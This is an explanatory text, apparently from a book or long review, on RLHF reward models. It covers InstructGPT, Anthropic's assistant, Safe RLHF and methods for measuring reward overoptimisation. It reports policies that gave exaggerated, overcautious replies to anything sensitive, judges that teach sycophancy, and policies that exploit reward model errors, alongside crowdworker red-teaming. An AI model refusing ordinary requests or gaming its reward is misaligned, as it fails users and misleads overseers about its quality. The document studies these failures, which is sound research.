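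Training the largest InstructGPT policy took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, suggests that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It adds in a footnote that the models available to customers were trained by a slightly different method, so the paper's figures may not describe them exactly.

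### Four tests of generalisation

Ouyang and colleagues tested generalisation in several ways, but only one test measured the reward model directly. They split the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on familiar labellers and 69.6% on new ones. (An appendix swaps these figures, apparently by mistake.) Every labeller had passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so the result shows that the reward model could predict the preferences of new members of a selected group.

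Agreement between labellers gives context for the reward model's accuracy. Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second set, hired from the same companies without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. So screening probably does not explain why the labels were consistent, although the second set may have judged easier comparisons.

The unscreened labellers, who had produced none of the training data, also judged the policy. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. Unlike the accuracy test, this comparison used responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. It shows that the policy had not merely learned the preferences of 40 particular people. It is weaker evidence about the reward model, which could have made many mistakes without causing the policy to lose to GPT-3.

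The fourth test was informal. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and labellers generally skipped tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, whereas GPT-3 produced more story prompts. When given the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story in English but kept calling the frog a "groda".

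The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. The examples are some evidence that the policy generalises, but almost none about the reward model. PPO's prompts were also mostly English, so the reward model rarely had to score a French story. Training on English requests probably changed how the policy treats requests in general, and it could respond to French ones because GPT-3 already knew French. A policy can therefore behave well on prompts where nobody has checked the reward model.

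InstructGPT tended to hedge even when the answer was clear. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. The reward model seems to have extended this to matters that are not uncertain.

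InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to the data, which contained few questions with false premises. They thought deliberately collecting difficult prompts could greatly reduce both problems.

There is also indirect evidence of overoptimisation. The researchers varied the KL coefficient β and had people rate the resulting policies. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. A policy trained with no penalty can exploit the reward model's errors, which would explain the poor rating at 0, though unstable training could have the same effect. Anthropic's team, by contrast, suspected that it didn't need the penalty.

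### Losses on benchmarks, and the pretraining mix

Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some tasks that customers' prompts seldom covered. The researchers called this an *alignment tax*, and worried that developers would avoid alignment methods with a high tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt. DROP and SQuAD test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage, and the last row shows results from a translation test. All scores are out of 100.

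| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On every benchmark except HellaSwag, the PPO policy scored much lower than the supervised model, so reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of those losses. The fix was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time. The researchers added a third term to the objective:

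objective = average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term adds a reward for predicting passages from GPT-3's original training data. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response the policy generated. At each step they calculated one update for PPO and another for the pretraining text, then applied the two together. They called the result PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to this version. Adding the pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance with little effect on labellers' preferences, but roughly doubled the training time.

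The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to keep the policy closer to an earlier model. Even with β at 2, a hundred times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably did not recover because PPO measures the divergence only on responses to customers' prompts, so the policy can stay close to its reference there while changing elsewhere. The pretraining term acts directly on other kinds of text.

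The fix also lowered scores on TruthfulQA. By automatic marking, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's answers were both truthful and informative 52% of the time after plain PPO but 29% with the pretraining mix, compared with 19% for GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic marking exaggerated the gains from PPO, so the exact figures are doubtful, but a drop is expected because pretraining text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. The researchers warned that mixing this text back in could make some unwanted behaviour more likely.

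The policy could get worse at translation even if the reward model scored responses to every customer's prompt perfectly, because the reward did not depend on translation. None of these losses is therefore a reward model error in the usual sense.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues described their result as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

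To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target. They suggested that a minority group's views might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group. They thought it impossible to satisfy everyone, and proposed models that different groups could adjust to their own values.

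OpenAI later consulted a wider public for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a set of contentious prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Disagreements clustered around political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is only a rough sign of public agreement with the rules, because all the participants could read English and the model doing the ranking had learned from human preference data.

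Choosing more representative judges would not be enough if the responses they compare are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People varied widely in whether they liked answers that reflected, for example, religious tradition or secular reasoning. The models' English answers nearly all leaned the same way and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses by independent sampling, the usual method, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values.

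InstructGPT's labellers also ranked independently sampled responses. A labeller who wanted a religious answer to a question about grief could not have expressed that preference if every response was secular. Zhang and colleagues showed that this affects training. They had a language model label existing preference data while simulating a judge who always favoured one set of values, then trained other models on those labels, which barely changed the models. When the responses instead came from a prompt asking for four answers with diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the models they were trained from about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge was simulated, but human labellers would face the same problem.

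Reward models can also acquire preferences from their starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

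The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. The difference narrowed during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A third family, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The original language models showed the same leanings before any preference training, which suggests the leanings came from pretraining.

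The controlled comparison is strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values, although the study used one-word answers, which are very different from normal responses, and measured only a few dimensions of value. Preference data contain little information about what the greatest thing ever is, so the reward model relies on what it learned from other text. InstructGPT's reward model and policy both started from versions of GPT-3, so any such leaning in GPT-3 could have influenced both the responses the policy produced and the scores the reward model gave them.

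It is harder to say whose opinions a reward model matches most closely. For *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to American opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, tended to be similar across models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a given group made almost no difference.

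That ranking may be misleading, because Elle converted the scores into percentages before comparing them. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers would give each a similar percentage, so it would seem closest to whichever group was most divided. The reward models were also small and are now old. The consistent order is a reason to check newer ones, but weak evidence that reward models share any group's views.

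## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, 2022

InstructGPT's labellers gave a single ranking to the responses for each prompt, so they had to settle any conflict between helpfulness and safety within that ranking. Bai and colleagues, whose paper on Anthropic's assistant followed soon afterwards, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained one reward model on both.

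Crowdworkers held open-ended typed conversations with a language model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they deliberately tried to provoke the model, a practice called *red-teaming*, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply.

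The comparisons came in three batches, each from better models than the last:

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model with best-of-n | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic controlled its labels much less tightly than OpenAI did. It mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it selected them for how well they wrote rather than how often they agreed with the researchers. The team hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. This approach probably contributed to the low agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Variety was also limited at first, when about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data.

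The very small KL penalty did little to restrain Anthropic's policies during reinforcement learning, so the result depended heavily on the reward model. Yet the larger policies did not get worse on benchmarks as InstructGPT had. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the policies with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the original language models on every benchmark but one, even though Anthropic mixed in no pretraining text. Smaller policies did get worse. RLHF therefore does not inevitably cause such losses, but the two companies' models, data and tests differed too much to show why their results differed.

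### Two qualities, one score

To see how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A reward model trained on only one of the qualities scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing when tested on the other, which means it had learned to prefer the wrong reply in most pairs. This makes sense for a request such as the bank robbery, where the most helpful reply is usually also the most harmful.

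Reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggested that the models may learn to recognise the kind of request and score the reply accordingly. Combining the two was easier with larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

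Although the reward model was accurate on both helpfulness and harmlessness, many early policies trained with it gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected the harmlessness data.

Choosing the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one, so the reward model could learn to score a bad reply above a worse one. But each conversation then continued from the worse reply, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of a model handling a harmful request well, for instance by explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". The reward model learned what to avoid but had little basis for ranking a thoughtful reply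 above a flat refusal. Refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful.

The scores from one of these runs fit this explanation. The policy's replies to red-teaming prompts scored near the very top of the range in the harmlessness data, while its replies to helpfulness prompts scored well inside the normal range. The policy had therefore been optimised too far on red-teaming prompts and not far enough on helpfulness prompts. This difference cannot be seen from a single KL figure for the whole policy.

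The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. An early trial had gone badly because people found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one. Anthropic's next method replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements based on written principles.

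Another option is to catch unusual requests before the policy answers them. The researchers measured how far a prompt's internal representation in the 52-billion-parameter model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. A random harmful prompt scored as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time when the measure used no harmful examples, and 94% of the time when it used ten. A similar measure might flag prompts on which a reward model has too little data to be trusted, but the researchers used theirs only to screen requests.

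*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) went further than Anthropic and separated helpfulness and harmlessness throughout training. Crowdworkers judged every pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 categories of harm. One model learned a reward for helpfulness, and another learned a *cost*, which is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The safety labels were needed to set the boundary at zero, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores.

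The policy then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a set limit. In practice, the researchers trained it on

objective = average reward − λ × average cost

and adjusted λ as they went. When the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the responses are safe enough, λ falls, which removes the incentive to refuse ever more requests.

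Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, each with new responses and new labels. The share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judgments, the model's rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of the weight on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even moderate values did worse than the adjustable weight.

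Crowdworkers also gave more consistent labels when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Some of the noise in ordinary preference data may therefore come from people weighing the two qualities differently rather than from carelessness.

Safe RLHF solves the problem of choosing a fixed balance, but it still depends on how well the two models generalise. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after the researchers started adding prompts from successful attacks. The limit also applies to the average cost, so many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones.

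### Honesty, and an answer about elections

Anthropic's paper did not focus on honesty. Bai and colleagues expected other techniques to train honest models more effectively than human feedback alone. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

The reward model nevertheless did well on an independent test of all three qualities, which used pairs of responses that Anthropic's researchers had compiled earlier. It chose the better response 86% of the time, while a team at Google had reported a human average of 75%. This is good evidence of generalisation, since the reward model was trained on quite different conversations. The human average may reflect how carefully Google's participants worked, so it is a rough benchmark rather than an upper limit on accuracy.

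In a few pairs, however, the reward model was wrong by a wide margin, and all of these mistakes involved honesty. The worst was on a question about how American presidential elections work. The reward model scored a fluent explanation of the Electoral College with several errors far above the better response, which admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The explanation referred to a government website, but it put the total number of electors at 270, which is the number needed to win out of 538, and left out the two electors that each state gets for its senators.

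The researchers pointed out that a person had written the misleading response, while the reward model had trained only on responses from language models. That would make the error a failure to generalise to an unfamiliar kind of text. But crowdworkers who don't check facts might well have preferred the confident explanation too, in which case the reward model predicted their judgement correctly. Training on more varied responses would help with the first problem, but the second calls for better-informed judges. The only way to tell which explanation is right would be to find out which of the two responses the crowdworkers preferred.

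In another of the paper's examples, the trained policy was asked about the origin of the word "gaol" and gave a plausible history with small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to find. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer gives a model the right incentives once its errors become too subtle for people to penalise. Judges can similarly teach a model sycophancy by rewarding agreeable answers over true ones.

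Some false answers have other causes. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the same model said yes, an answer any crowdworker would have marked down. Training raised the larger policies' scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, so asking people to reward honesty seems to have had some effect even without systematic checking.

### Checking one reward model with another

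OpenAI's summarisation team had measured overoptimisation by asking people to judge each policy, which is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They randomly split the comparisons collected before the weekly updates into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other.

The test works because some of a reward model's errors come from the particular comparisons in its data. A policy can learn to exploit those errors, but a reward model trained on different comparisons should not share them. The two models' average scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, as would be expected from overoptimisation.

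Larger reward models were more robust when policies were trained against them. The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, first against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and then against reward models of the same size as each policy. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter one. Some of the small policies were unstable in training, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

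Reward models that differ modestly in accuracy on held-out comparisons can evidently differ much more in how well they withstand optimisation. According to a formula the researchers fitted to the helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about half a point. The largest reward model was about 4,000 times bigger than the smallest, so by this formula it would be only about 6 points more accurate.

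The split-data test can miss overoptimisation, as the researchers acknowledged, because the two reward models may share errors. Both learned from the same group of crowdworkers, who judged similar replies from the same models, and both started from the same kind of language model. If crowdworkers tended to choose long replies whatever their quality, both reward models would learn to favour length. A policy could then raise both scores by writing longer replies. A gap between the scores is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but a close match is only weak evidence against it.

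In the same experiments, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy for much of training, so doubling the gain meant about four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change of size ε to the starting policy. Nothing had tuned that policy to the new reward, so the average reward should change in proportion to ε. The KL divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum and grows in proportion to ε². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. For the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the approximation becomes

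gain in average score ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the starting policy.

This relation helps to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given score, but not whether its responses will improve. In the earlier example with three responses, σ is about 1.07. The formula predicts score gains of 0.62 when β is 2 and 2.39 when β is 0.5, close to the actual gains of 0.65 and 2.62. But the expected true value falls from 0.91 to −1.70 as β drops from 2 to 0.5. The formula contains only the score being optimised, so it holds about equally well whether or not that score is accurate.

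For their final models, the researchers also collected human judgements at several points in training and compared them with the reward model's predicted ratings. The policies improved a lot, but the predicted ratings were much too high. The reward model also tended to score the policies' replies above those of professional writers. Crowdworkers preferred the main policy's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, but the researchers thought the reward model's higher scores might largely reflect overfitting.

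Exploited errors inflated the predictions, but so did the conversations used to make them. For each prediction, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had already taken part in. When crowdworkers tested the models, the two models being compared wrote all the replies, so the conversations developed differently. Scoring those conversations instead removed a significant part of the gap. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the prompts a reward model scores as well as the responses, because the policy's earlier replies in a conversation become part of the next prompt.

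### Fresh labels for better responses

Anthropic's main remedy was *iterated online RLHF*. As in OpenAI's summarisation work, the team collected each batch of labels on the latest policy's replies. About once a week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, which could leave crowdworkers with only near-duplicates to compare. The team reduced this risk by giving them several policies at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

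The final reward model, trained on all three batches, correctly ordered 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the best-of-n batch and 67% from the batch from RLHF models. The researchers took the decline as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart, and saw this as a reason to keep collecting labels on them. Training on fresh labels did not make the reward model as accurate on the newest replies as on the oldest, although the newest batch was also much smaller than the others.

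Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly process to earlier ones. Those policies were also trained using about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another using the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixture.

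This is the paper's best evidence that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels. It doesn't isolate the effect of collecting responses from the updated policy each week, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The researchers also thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better.

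*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for the idea. The paper derives a limit on how badly RLHF can generalise, and one term in it measures the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. Collecting comparisons between responses closer to the policy's own can reduce that term. The analysis gives no rule for how many new labels a developer should collect.

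### Updating the reward model without new labels

Weekly labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a reward model accurate without new human labels as the policy changes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt using Anthropic's published comparisons.

Researchers trained ten reward models on the same crowdworker comparisons, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten results for each pair. In about 25% of pairs, the average favoured the response that the crowdworker had rejected, even though all ten models had trained on that crowdworker's label. OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the ten models most strongly supported that label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. Many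 of the opposed labels are probably mistakes, though GPT-4 and the reward models could also share preferences that the crowdworkers did not have.

Wang and colleagues noticed that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy moves away from the labelled data, and proposed a method called MetaRM to address this. Each MetaRM update starts with several responses from the current policy to the same prompt. The method temporarily changes the reward model so that the scores of these responses move further apart. It then calculates the usual loss on the original human comparisons using the changed model, and applies the resulting correction to the unchanged model. The reward model therefore learns more from the human comparisons that also help to separate the new responses.

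The researchers alternated these updates with reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often human judges preferred each round's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
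| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Reddit summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The best round for each task also beat ordinary PPO. On helpfulness, for example, it won 67% of comparisons and lost 5%. These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the best round was chosen after the results were known. The win rate eventually fell in every task, and in the fourth round of dialogue training the reward kept rising while other signs of quality did not, which suggests overoptimisation. Gains from repeated rounds may run out even with new labels. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), they began to level off after three rounds.

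MetaRM's obvious weakness is that it pushes a reward model's scores apart without adding information about which response deserves the higher score. That information still comes only from the old comparisons.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states* as an additional input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model calculates internally as it processes text. The researchers had found that responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Hidden states also change as the policy changes, which might help the reward model keep up with it.

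At each training step, R2M updates only the reward model layers that read the hidden states and produce the score. These layers are a small part of the model, so updating them takes little enough compute to do continuously. The reward model scores a group of responses to one prompt, and the method treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, so no human labelling is needed. Because responses become more alike late in training, an extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

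Huang and colleagues tested R2M on chat and on the Reddit summarisation task. The first column of figures gives win rates, corrected for response length, on the automatic chat test AlpacaEval 2 for a policy based on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| Reward model during reinforcement learning | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Final scoring layer updated on its own scores | 31.0% | 66.9% |
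| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, lower than with a frozen reward model. On summaries, a reward model that learned from its own scores without the hidden states also produced a worse policy than a frozen one (middle row). R2M's gains did not come from longer responses, since the Llama policy's answers were shorter with R2M than with the frozen reward model.

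R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The gain is useful, but the prompts for reinforcement learning also came from UltraFeedback, so the test does not measure the reward model's accuracy on responses from the policy it had just trained. Giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states could also create a new weakness, since reinforcement learning might favour states that raise the score without improving the text.

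*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler source of labels. Its reward model learns to predict the average score that the current policy will get on each prompt. It then treats responses that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six public tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.24% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.68%, and 33.9% on a harder chat test, up from 30.2%.

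Training a reward model on its own scores can help if the model is usually right when two responses' scores are far apart, because it can then apply what it has learned to the policy's new responses. Random errors should partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones will not. Anthropic's reward model gave the fluent, inaccurate answer about elections a far higher score than the honest one. A method that takes its labels from those scores would label the inaccurate answer as better and train the reward model to favour it more strongly.

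## Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated human judge

Collecting human judgements for every point on an overoptimisation curve is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, and could then score any policy optimised against a proxy.

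The policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gold scores required only computing time, so they could trace a full curve for each size of reward model and dataset.

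The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so no policy can fool the judge as the simulated robot hand fooled people. It therefore measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The second gap is easy to find in the published samples. When a prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the gold model rated an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles (0.55) above "A sponge" (0.48). The gold model and its proxies also came from the same family of models, so they may share errors that the experiment cannot detect.

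### The shape of the curve

Bai and colleagues had found that the score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. They write R for the average gold reward, counted from zero at the starting policy. Two formulas fitted their curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines the later losses.

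The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Best-of-n has lost its entire gain when d reaches α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning has lost its gain when d reaches exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

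They found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the curves they had already seen proves little. Best-of-n allowed a stricter test because its KL divergence follows directly from n. Rank all the responses a policy might give from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n samples falls at rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

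KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold rewards well.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. This is a practical limitation, because a developer normally sees only the proxy reward and would like to use it to decide when to stop optimising.

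### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew. In this formula, a small fall in β moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. If α/β rises from 2 to 3, the KL divergence at the peak grows more than sevenfold.

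Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold reward, but four passes through the same 2,000 did not. It surprised the researchers that large reward models needed as many comparisons as small ones before they began to learn. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be specific to the set-up. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

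A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a reward model faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Most of the runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised a policy's proxy reward at a given divergence but not its gold reward, which depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping the training early would have done. This may be why people rated InstructGPT policies trained without a penalty so poorly, since a policy moves further in a run of fixed length if there is no penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that their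 result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

**The method of optimisation.** As in the summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy further than best-of-n did for the same gain. Some of that movement is wasted, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. To measure this waste, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple derived the largest score gain that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence, and estimated it from samples of the starting model (*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, 2026). In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit at every divergence, while PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)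 stayed well below it. At the highest divergences, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to stay close to the limit, far too many for everyday use.

That limit applies to the score being optimised, so a method can reach it and still overoptimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more similar. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method, but it is a poor measure for comparing different methods.

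### The value of fresh labels

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts how much a developer gains by collecting new labels as the policy changes, as Anthropic did every week. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh labels over k rounds add βd log k compared with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd but requires twice as much labelling as the previous doubling.

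The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for large k, because if each round could reach its own peak, the highest reachable gold reward would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. The researchers expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* support this expectation, since gains levelled off after three rounds. Overoptimisation also shrank from round to round but didn't disappear. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original policy, which gives up the accumulated distance that the formula requires.

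### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had divided the law into four effects in 2018.

The *regressional* effect is the familiar selection for lucky errors. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error averaging zero, and both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected gold reward of a response with a given proxy reward is

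mean + (proxy − mean) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

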